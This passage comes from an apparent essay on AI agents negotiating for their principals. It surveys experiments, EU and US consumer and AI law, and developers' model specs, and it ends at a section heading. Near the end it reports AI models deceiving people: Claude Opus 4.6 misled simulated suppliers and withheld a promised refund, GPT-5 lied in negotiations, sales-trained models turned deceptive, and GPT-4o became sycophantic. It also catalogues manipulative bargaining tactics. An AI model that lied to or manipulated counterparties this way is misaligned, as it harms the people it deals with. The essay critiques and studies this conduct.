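A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. They also ranked ten of the books so that the researchers could score the results. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a report for the Swedish news site Realtid, gives the main figures. There were 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also to make sure that everyone got a book they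 liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved the outcome by six times as much.

Even that small lead may come partly from the other agents' generosity. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. These agents gave up some of their own principals' satisfaction. That is harmless when the books are free, but an agent buying a car would need its principal's permission to do the same.

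The agents' biggest handicap was that they didn't know their principals well. After the five-minute chat, an agent shown two books was right 61 per cent of the time about which one its principal preferred, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The owner's agent would have the same difficulty. If it never learned that she needed the car for two more weeks, it couldn't bargain for that time.

Both experiments had agents on every side and involved little or no money, so they can't show how much an unassisted person would lose. They do suggest that telling every agent to be kind would not make up for a difference in quality between the models.

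### Having an agent and letting it work

People may also refuse the help or undo it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with a bonus that depended on their gains. Each group played three games, and in each game everyone had access to a different form of the same AI model:

- An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change.
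- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not alter it.

Players could always ignore the AI and act for themselves. When players were asked which form they would choose for another game, 44 per cent picked the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted none. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gain, by about 8 per cent of the largest possible gain.

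The likely reason is that people watered down the AI's proposals. They changed 29 per cent of the offers they had asked the adviser for, lowering them more often than raising them. After hearing from the coach, they kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96 per cent of the time. If an adviser told the car's owner to hold out for $9,100, she might well ask for $8,800 to avoid seeming greedy.

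The benefit of delegating is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three forms of help, and their comparison groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The adviser and coach were also at a disadvantage, because the model used about ten of the 60 seconds players had for each turn.

Zhu and colleagues found that, in games with the delegate, players who never used it to make an offer gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier games without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. An agent that proposes good trades can benefit the people it trades with. But this result also fell short of significance after correction, and the players who chose to go without help may simply have been better at the game. The chip game also offers much more room for mutual gain than haggling over the price of one car, because most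 trades in it increase the total value.

### Who gets the good agents?

Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large competition between AI negotiators, thinks capable models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. But she also thinks the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

Both could happen at once. Suppose the car sells for $8,500 when only the buyer has an agent, $8,800 when the owner has a cheap one, and $9,100 when her agent is as good as his. The cheap agent earns her $300, but she still loses $300 because he could pay for a better one. An owner with no agent may do worse than she would today, because more buyers will have one.

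People also differ in how much effort they will make. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how people weigh better decisions against less effort. Someone who sells a car once in eight years will probably use whatever agent her phone or the marketplace offers. If the marketplace earns more from buyers than from sellers, she has reason to ask whose interests its agent serves.

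A business can defeat the remedy by refusing to deal with a customer's agent. As Manchon recounts, Amazon sued to keep out Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can shop for its user. Amazon argued that Comet had entered its store without authorisation while disguised as an ordinary browser. A federal judge blocked Comet, but an appeals court lifted that order in August 2026 because it was the user who was accessing Amazon's computers. The case continues. Comet places orders and doesn't haggle, but a shop that could exclude it could presumably also exclude an agent that negotiates.

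Zach Shefska of CarEdge, which sells such an agent, says in his interview with Kern that he doesn't think the law should make every business negotiate with every agent. He accepts that a dealer may check that a real customer has authorised the agent. But he argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from that person's agent. He also predicts that dealers who refuse will lose customers to those who don't.

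The argument is strongest against a firm that uses software to bargain with the public, because it can hardly object to facing the same thing. But if a private seller like the car's owner writes "no bots, please" in her advertisement, she isn't protecting an advantage over anyone, and refusing to deal with bots may be the easiest way for her to get a fair negotiation. A buyer's agent should respect that and let the buyer write to her himself.

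### When the consumer is the stronger side

The buyer in the car sale is a consumer, and his agent outbargains another private individual. People tend instead to picture a company's agent squeezing a customer, and to welcome a customer's agent as a way of fighting back.

A small landlord can be in the same position. Suppose a retired bus driver relies on the rent from one flat. Similar flats nearby rent for $1,450 a month. Her tenant would pay $1,500 rather than move, and she would accept $1,300 rather than risk an empty month. His agent asks for a lower rent, waits, and gets her to agree to $1,340. By Wertheimer's standard, that rent is $110 a month too low, and it makes no difference that she is the landlord.

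If the landlord were a company with 5,000 flats that had agreed to the same below-market rent, it would have a much weaker complaint, because it could easily have used its own agent and one empty flat would hardly matter to it.

The tenant might be poorer than the retired driver, in which case some people would welcome the low rent. *Transactional fairness in consumer markets* distinguishes whether a buyer and a seller have treated each other fairly from whether the outcome makes society more equal. A low rent can make society more equal and still be unfair to the driver. An agent is poorly placed to judge the effect on equality, because it seldom knows how well off the other person is and shouldn't pry to find out.

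However, the agent can usually estimate the market price, so it can tell when it is about to push someone well below that price. It shouldn't secretly hand over its principal's money to correct this, because the gain is his to keep or give up. It should tell him: "Flats like this rent for about $1,450. She's worried about an empty month, so I could probably get $1,340. Do you want me to try?" Many tenants would say yes. Others would settle for $1,400 to stay on good terms with the landlord, but an agent told only to get the lowest rent would not have given them that choice.

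## Legal limits on tactics used against people

A court would not undo the sale of the car merely because $8,500 was $600 below the competitive price. Contract law mostly leaves prices to the parties but restricts how one side can get the other to agree. Whether the law helps the owner depends on the tactic, on where she lives and, more than one might expect, on whether the buyer is in business.

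### Misrepresentation and sales talk

The law of misrepresentation protects anyone who makes a contract, including a private seller. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a person can cancel a contract if the other side's fraudulent or material misrepresentation led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. A misrepresentation is material if it is likely to sway a reasonable person. The agent's invented sale at $8,200 clearly meets this test. English law is similar.

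A half-truth can also count as misrepresentation. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the sale particulars for an English estate described farms as let to tenants but left out that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court released the buyer from the purchase. The particulars also called some of the land "fertile and improvable", but the court dismissed this as an auctioneer's flourish. Lawyers call such sales talk *puffery*, and the American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1918 that there are "some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously".

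Courts generally treat a bluff like "He can't go above $8,500" as something no bargainer should rely on, much as the lawyers' conduct rules do. Inventing a rival offer is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises, and the tenant agreed to match it. The tenant sued, saying there was no such offer, and the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the claim. Inventing another car "lined up at $8,600" looks very similar to what the landlord was accused of.

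Giving an opinion is normally legally safe, so a human buyer could tell the owner that her car is worth about $8,300. But the Restatement makes exceptions when the listener reasonably believes that the speaker has special skill, judgment or objectivity, and when the listener is particularly susceptible to that kind of statement. Shen and Jin found that people tend to credit algorithms with such expertise, so an agent's low valuation might count as a misrepresentation where the same words from an ordinary buyer would not.

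The rare car is a harder case. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that a tobacco buyer had no duty to tell the seller that the war with Britain was over, although the news sharply raised the price. The Restatement is stricter and treats silence as a false assertion when speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal and staying quiet would breach good faith. The owner could argue that this rule covers a buyer who knows about the special engine and says nothing.

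All these rules apply only when someone has a false belief about the facts, so they don't cover an opening offer with no chance of acceptance, a decoy option or a long series of polite messages. Doctrines like the one in the Amadio case cover more tactics, but they protect only people under a special disadvantage.

### The average consumer and the blacklist

European consumer law covers much more, but only when a business is selling to a consumer. The main statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it applies before, during and after a sale, and to any trader targeting consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

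Under the general test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the *average consumer*, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. The case concerned an Italian bank that offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together. The court also held that framing an offer this way is not unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator has to show how it affected people's choices.

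If a trader can foresee that a practice will distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, the test uses an average member of that group instead. This rule protects groups, but a haggling agent may find a weakness specific to one customer.

The directive also forbids aggressive practices, including *undue influence*. This means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to decide. (The term has a narrower meaning in contract law.) Judges must consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A shop's AI agent that pressed a grieving customer at midnight would risk breaching the directive.

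An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove an effect on the average consumer. Several entries describe tactics that an AI negotiator might use:

- falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision
- giving materially inaccurate information about the market so that a consumer buys on worse than normal terms
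- making persistent and unwanted solicitations by e-mail or other remote media
- telling a consumer explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless she buys

The ban on false time limits covers "offer ends tonight" when the same price will be available tomorrow. It doesn't cover a needless deadline that the seller keeps, because that statement is true. The ban on pleading for one's livelihood, however, applies even when the plea is true, so a shop's agent may not make such a plea at all.

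The directive doesn't require a large loss either. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for his subscription, which cost him about €18. The Court of Justice held that a single mistake affecting one consumer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. Invented sales, false deadlines and made-up rivals all meet this definition.

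Unlike the European directive, Section 5 also covers businesses that buy from consumers. In 2022 the FTC acted against Opendoor, which uses software to price houses and buys them from their owners. Opendoor had told owners that they would make more by selling to it than on the open market. According to the FTC, most of those who sold to Opendoor made thousands of dollars less than they would have on the open market. The company agreed to pay $62 million. A car dealer whose AI agent described a low offer for someone's car as "market value" would be making the same kind of claim.

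A practice can be *unfair* without misleading anyone, but only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The owner could walk away from a decoy, so a regulator would have to argue that people can't reasonably avoid an effect they don't notice. Small losses are less of an obstacle because, under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial.

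Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. Individuals have to rely on state consumer laws, many of which let them sue.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques and applies only when all of its elements are present.

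The ban covers AI systems on the market or in use, and it binds the companies that supply them and those that use them professionally. Obligations on users don't apply to purely personal activity, so the car buyer is probably exempt, but the company that supplied his agent isn't.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A decoy option could therefore qualify even though it involves no lie. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and do not bind courts.

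The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision and causing her to take one she would not otherwise have taken. The effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. Proving it for one seller is difficult because nobody knows what she would have accepted without the decoy. A randomised experiment would provide better evidence.

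The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person who makes it, to someone else or to a group. Financial harm counts. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm accumulates or can be reversed.

Losing a few hundred dollars in a negotiation would usually not count as significant harm. The owner who takes $8,500 instead of $8,800 is still $500 better off than if she had sold to the dealer. The loss might count as significant for someone who would face eviction without that $300 for rent.

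A regulator could also argue that harm should be counted across the whole market. The article mentions harm to a group, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) mentions harm that accumulates over time. If one supplier's agent manipulated 100,000 sellers out of $300 each, they would lose $30 million in total. It is uncertain whether a court would add up losses that are each too small to count on their own. It should, because otherwise the ban would not cover software that takes a small amount from each of many people, however large the total.

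Article 5(1)(b) forbids an AI system to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", whether or not it uses a manipulative technique. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Under the guidelines, economic situations can include temporary unemployment and heavy debt, so the prohibition might cover an agent that targeted sellers in debt. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning would presumably exclude the widow's grief, though Article 5(1)(a) could still cover an agent that manipulated her.

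### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the 2005 directive and carry over its substance. It isn't law, and the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions by the next day, when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed it. According to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, all of it would be binding by 2030 at the latest under the timetable.

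The proposal would extend the vulnerability test to cover grief. It replaces "infirmity" with disability and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

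Article 10 would also prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A decoy in a shop's chat window could break that rule without any false statement. The blacklist would grow to 62 practices, ten of them *dark patterns* (manipulative interface designs). *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* mentions creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. FishBargain's random warnings that an item may soon sell out would be an obvious target if a business used them on European consumers.

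The limit on personalised prices is much weaker. Article 13 would forbid a trader from using profiling to set a price in a way likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that traders would not have to process extra data to find out. That protects privacy, but it also gives traders some reason not to check. In the Stubbings case, the High Court of Australia refused to reward not checking.

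The proposal also has rules on AI agents, but they protect the agent's user. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would let consumers choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the contracts their agent proposes. If the agent's supplier is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user chose. The car's buyer would then learn whether his agent had a conflict of interest, but the rule wouldn't help the owner on the other side of the deal.

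### Personalised prices and hidden bots

New York requires only disclosure. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025). A business that uses an algorithm to set a consumer's price from their personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). Retailers challenged the requirement as compelled speech, but a federal court upheld it because the notice is "plainly factual" (The Fashion Law, *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*). EU law has required a comparable disclosure since 2022 for prices personalised by automated decisions.

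From the notice, a customer learns that her data affected the price, but not whether the seller inferred that she was rich, desperate or bad at arithmetic. It is also unclear how well the law applies to haggling. The law firm Proskauer distinguishes prices based on market conditions from prices based on one consumer's data. A bot that lowers its price because a shopper typed "£500" is responding to that one consumer, but she gave it the number to influence the price.

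Other places have gone further and banned the practice, which critics call *surveillance pricing*. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and the city of Seattle. New Jersey's ban appears to apply to groceries (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). New York City's council passed a broader ban on 12 November 2026, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, when a state bill had already been waiting months for the governor's signature. The council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Such an app would be exploiting a customer's weak position rather than an error in judgment, so these bans forbid some conduct that would otherwise count as hard bargaining. The city's bill exempts legitimate and transparent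 discounts, and the owner of a haggling bot would no doubt argue that the exemption covers everything the bot offers.

Several states also regulate bots that pass for people. California's 2018 law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or sale. That is a lot to prove, and an agent that hid what it was but told no other lie might not violate the law. Maine's simpler 2025 law prohibits a business from letting a chatbot mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer otherwise. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a consumer clearly asks.

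### A private seller and a truthful trick

Nearly all the consumer rules assume that the stronger party is a business and the weaker one is a customer. The car's owner is neither a business nor a customer, and the table shows how much protection she would have in each jurisdiction.

| Law | If the buyer is a private person | If the buyer is a dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Protects her | Protects her |
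| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No protection | Only if the purchase is tied to selling her something |
| FTC Act | None against the buyer; possibly against the agent's supplier | Protects her |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Against the agent's supplier, if the harm is significant | Also against the dealer, if the harm is significant |
| New York's pricing law | No protection | No protection |
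| California's bot law | If the bot hides its identity in order to deceive her | The same |

The directive is weak even against a dealer, because it covers sales to consumers but not purchases from them. The Commission's guidance extends it to some trade-ins, where the dealer pays partly through a discount on another car. Britain has closed this gap, and its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers traders who buy from consumers. New York's law applies to any "entity", including a natural person, but it protects only people buying or receiving goods.

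State consumer laws in America often don't cover sales between private individuals. In *Lantner v. Carson* (1978), the highest court in Massachusetts held that home buyers could not use the state's consumer statute against private owners selling their own home. The case for this exemption is weaker when one private party has professional software, which is a good reason to place duties on the software's supplier.

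A second gap in the law concerns truthful tactics that work only through a bias. The directive may cover some of these, because it treats a factually correct statement as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. A shop that split up a price to hide the total could therefore be liable. A decoy doesn't deceive in this way, because the customer understands each offer correctly. Neither does an opening offer chosen only as an anchor, or a series of polite reminders that stops short of harassment. Misrepresentation law doesn't cover these three tactics. The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices and the directive's general test might, but both require evidence of how the tactic affected consumers' choices. Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to describing these tactics, but it requires significant harm, which excludes most haggling.

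Lawmakers have reason to be cautious about a general ban on "exploiting biases", because every offer has some framing and any disappointed seller could claim that a number had anchored her. A ban on particular tactics, such as decoys and false precision, would be easier to apply.

### When nobody told the agent to do it

Even if the buyer asked only for a good price and the agent invented the $8,200 sale itself, the agent can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

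The owner's claim would therefore be against the buyer. She can probably cancel the sale even if he knew nothing about the lie, since a material misrepresentation is enough without fraud. Winning damages for fraud is harder, because fraud depends on what somebody knew or believed, and no person made the statement. English law helps her because, under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the buyer would owe damages unless he could prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe what she was told. The fact that his software wrote the statement is a poor ground if he knew that such software makes things up.

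A business is even less able to avoid liability by blaming its agent. The European directive does not require intent, as the cable company's case showed. Under Utah's law, a business cannot defend a consumer claim by saying that generative AI made the statement. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously, although they can still dispute that the system caused the harm.

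The owner would find it harder to claim against the developer. She has no contract with the company that built the agent, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not a bad price. Regulators have more scope to act. The AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques may apply even if nobody planned this one, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, and the Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulation from its training data. A developer who had tested for such behaviour and tried to prevent it would have a stronger defence than one who had not tested.

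It seems right that the buyer should give up a gain he got through a lie, even an innocent one, because it was never properly his. But he can't retrain the agent or see what it tells other sellers, so penalties meant to stop the tactic should fall on the agent's developer or the firm that deploys it. Either way, someone has to discover the lie first. The seller is unlikely to check whether a sale the agent cited really happened unless the law requires someone to keep the agent's messages and the records behind its claims.

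## What AI developers tell their models to do

A developer can rule out a tactic before any court considers it, because the developer trains the model that the agent runs on. Companies around the world have begun to publish *model specifications*, documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing them. Many of the rules in these documents are about the people who use a model, but the car's owner isn't using the model, only answering its messages.

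### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its specification for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026 and does not appear to have revised it by late November. In it, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to act for *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, and for *users*, the people who talk to those products. When the other side in a negotiation is neither, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

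The agent may therefore take the buyer's side, and if the owner writes "tell me his limit", it doesn't have to obey. But Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and that includes the owner. Anthropic forbids even white lies, such as praising a disappointing present, so Claude can't bluff about the buyer's limit either. Its rule on such bluffs is stricter than the one for American lawyers. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like one of the constitution's *hard constraints*, a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, though honesty isn't on that list.

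A defender of bluffing can't justify bluffing the owner by appealing to the exception for *performative assertions*, which both sides know are not sincere, like lines in a role-play. She doesn't know which of the agent's statements to discount. The argument from consent also failed in her case. The exception might cover two dealers who bluff each other every week.

Anthropic lets Claude appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and bars it from persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Anthropic also defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and a decoy offer fits that definition well enough. Taken literally, the ban on persuasion techniques does not cover decoys, because it applies only to attempts to convince people that something is true, and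 a decoy changes what a person chooses without convincing them of anything.

### Who counts as a user?

Anthropic words some of its rules for everyone and others only for users.

| Rule | Whom the wording covers |
|---|---|
| Don't lie or actively deceive | Anyone Claude interacts with |
| Appeal to emotion only accurately and relevantly | People |
| Don't exploit biases | People |
| Don't mislead by selective emphasis or technically true statements | The user |
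| Volunteer helpful information | The user |
| Offer balanced perspectives | The user |
| Don't create false urgency or exploit emotions | Users |
| Don't deny being an AI when sincerely asked | Users |

Some of this narrowness makes sense, because an agent that had to volunteer everything useful to the owner and give her a balanced view of the price would be representing both sides. So the constitution doesn't clearly require Claude to tell her that her car is a rare version, unless being "considerate" requires it.

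The narrow wording on half-truths looks more like an accident. If Claude may not deceive anyone, it may not list three cheap sales as "recent sales" and let the owner assume there were no others. Nor may it create false urgency, which is a kind of lie. A needless deadline that the buyer sticks to is harder to rule out because it is real, so the owner would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation. A neighbouring rule forbids deceiving "the human" into thinking that Claude is human, and its wording seems broad enough to stop an agent from posing as an ordinary customer, as Qwen did.

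Whether someone is a user depends on their role in the conversation. If a shop built its haggling bot on Claude, a customer bargaining over a £5 top in the chat window would be a user and would have every protection in the table, even though the bot was bargaining against her. The car's owner, who receives messages from the buyer's personal agent, would not be a user and would have less protection, even though more money is at stake.

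The rules for users fit haggling badly in another way. An operator may not have Claude withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests, and any customer would profit from knowing a shop's lowest price. Presumably Anthropic doesn't mean to ban keeping that price secret, since it also lets operators tell Claude not to reveal certain things. Askell and colleagues expect to write more detailed guidance for agents that work with greater autonomy, and a paragraph on counterparties would be a good addition to it.

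The honesty rules also cover only Claude's own statements. If the buyer asks Claude to draft a message and sends it under his own name, the constitution's rules on avoiding harm apply instead. These require Claude to weigh harms against benefits, so they are more likely to allow a small lie.

### OpenAI and Google

According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The car's owner is plainly affected, but professional norms may not help her much, because they often permit professional negotiators to bluff.

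How well a rule protects someone negotiating with an AI depends on who can override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. *Root* rules, which nobody can override, are at the top, followed by OpenAI's system rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines that give way to hints in the context. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Users can still explicitly override a user-level default.

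In the February 2025 version, the rule against lying was a default of this kind, and it was about misleading the user. That is sensible if only the user might be deceived, since a user who wants to play a bluffing game can waive the rule. In the car sale, though, the buyer would waive the rule and the owner would be deceived. If OpenAI still treats honesty this way, the default stops protecting the owner once the buyer asks the model to lie.

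Higher rules would still give her some protection. OpenAI pledges not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that it has kept this pledge. Using decoys on thousands of sellers would seem to count as such manipulation, although a single misleading message might not. Under root rules, models should also avoid breaking the law.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI forbids people to use it for fraud, scams and other deceptive actions, but gives the model no guidance on how to bargain. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists dangerous capabilities to watch for. The addition covers models that could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, a much more serious harm than overpaying for a car.

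### Four instructions from a principal

If the buyer tells his agent to open very low, the agent can offer $8,100. An offer isn't an assertion, so no honesty rule applies, and both companies want their models to follow reasonable instructions without demanding a justification. An offer of $6,000 made only to shift the owner's judgment is more doubtful under Anthropic's ban on exploiting biases. But the ban can't sensibly cover every number that has an anchoring effect, and the constitution leaves the model to decide which offers it rules out.

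He also tells the agent to hide his limit. Anthropic addresses a similar case, in which an operator wants its instructions to Claude kept secret. Claude may refuse to reveal them but may not deny that they exist. By analogy, the agent can write "I don't discuss his budget" but not "He can't go above $8,500".

An agent can keep a limit secret and still act on it in a way that costs its principal money. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents with large budgets tended to settle early, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets won bigger discounts on the same products. A buyer worried about this could give his agent a lower figure and raise it if necessary, as long as the agent doesn't present the lower figure as final.

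When the owner refuses $8,500, the buyer tells the agent to make her feel guilty. If he has lost his job and agrees to let the agent mention it, Claude may do so, since the appeal is accurate and relevant. But he asked the agent to produce a feeling, not to convey a particular fact, so an agent following the constitution should decline to write that she is letting him down and offer to state his situation once instead. A model following OpenAI's approach might first consider whether the buyer would regret the message. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in the new Spec about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that concern, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. This approach protects the buyer from acting in anger, but it protects the owner only if the buyer changes his mind.

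Two years later, the buyer sells the car through the same agent and tells it to say, falsely, that another buyer is coming on Saturday. Claude should refuse, because this is a direct lie to someone it is dealing with. A model following OpenAI's Spec also has a strong reason to refuse, even if the seller can switch off the honesty default, because inventing a rival buyer to raise the price may be fraud.

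Anthropic says that when Claude refuses part of a task, it should not quietly do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best. An agent that won't invent another buyer therefore has to tell its principal so, though it need not explain why. The principal can then decide whether to negotiate for himself.

### Advice from law firms

Anthropic seems to recognise that its rules on negotiation are incomplete. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's account of the story, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers push a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

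One idea it has explored is a signed document, similar to a power of attorney, in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网, retelling the same story, says the "negotiation norms" under study are for models dealing with each other. Norms for a model negotiating with an unassisted person would need to be different, because a person can't read every listing or answer at all hours.

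A signed mandate would help the owner if it recorded that the buyer had accepted limits on his agent's tactics, but not if it recorded only his price and his wish to win. She isn't a party to the mandate either way, so a published rule would help her more.

Lawyers' rules are also an awkward standard of honesty for AI models, because they would let a model bluff about a client's limit. But the company could usefully borrow the lawyer's duty to correct an unrepresented person who misunderstands whose side the lawyer is on.

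According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers noted in their report on Project Swap that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggested that AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. An exam could also test how the agent treats the person it negotiates with.

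### Whether models comply

Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, which covers only its general-purpose models. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) describes an earlier case in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though OpenAI's Spec discouraged this. One cause was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

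El and Zou (2025) tested a similar effect in *Moloch's Bargain* by training small language models to write sales pitches that won over simulated customers. In their headline result, sales rose by 6.3 per cent, and deceptive marketing rose by 14 per cent even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Real customers might have reacted differently, but a developer who trains an agent to get better prices should expect training to encourage deception in the same way.

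The made-up alternatives that Shah and colleagues counted and the lies that GPT-5 told other models in *PieArena* would all break a flat ban on lying. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model misled suppliers about rivals' prices and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. The suppliers and customers were simulated, and the model may have realised this. The instruction was also unusually ruthless, but nobody had told the model to lie, and a buyer in a hurry could easily type something similar.

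Tests of manipulation need to measure how often a model tries it separately from how well it works. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026), more than 10,000 people in Britain, India and the United States talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how successful it was. Counting guilt trips in an agent's messages would therefore show whether it was breaking the rules, but not how much money sellers were losing.

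*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for compliance with its Model Spec. A suite like this could include car sales in which lying would get the model a better deal. GPT-6.1-sol's good results in Jiang and colleagues' study suggest that models can pass such tests, at least when a customer is asking them for advice.

### When the principal doesn't ask for a lie

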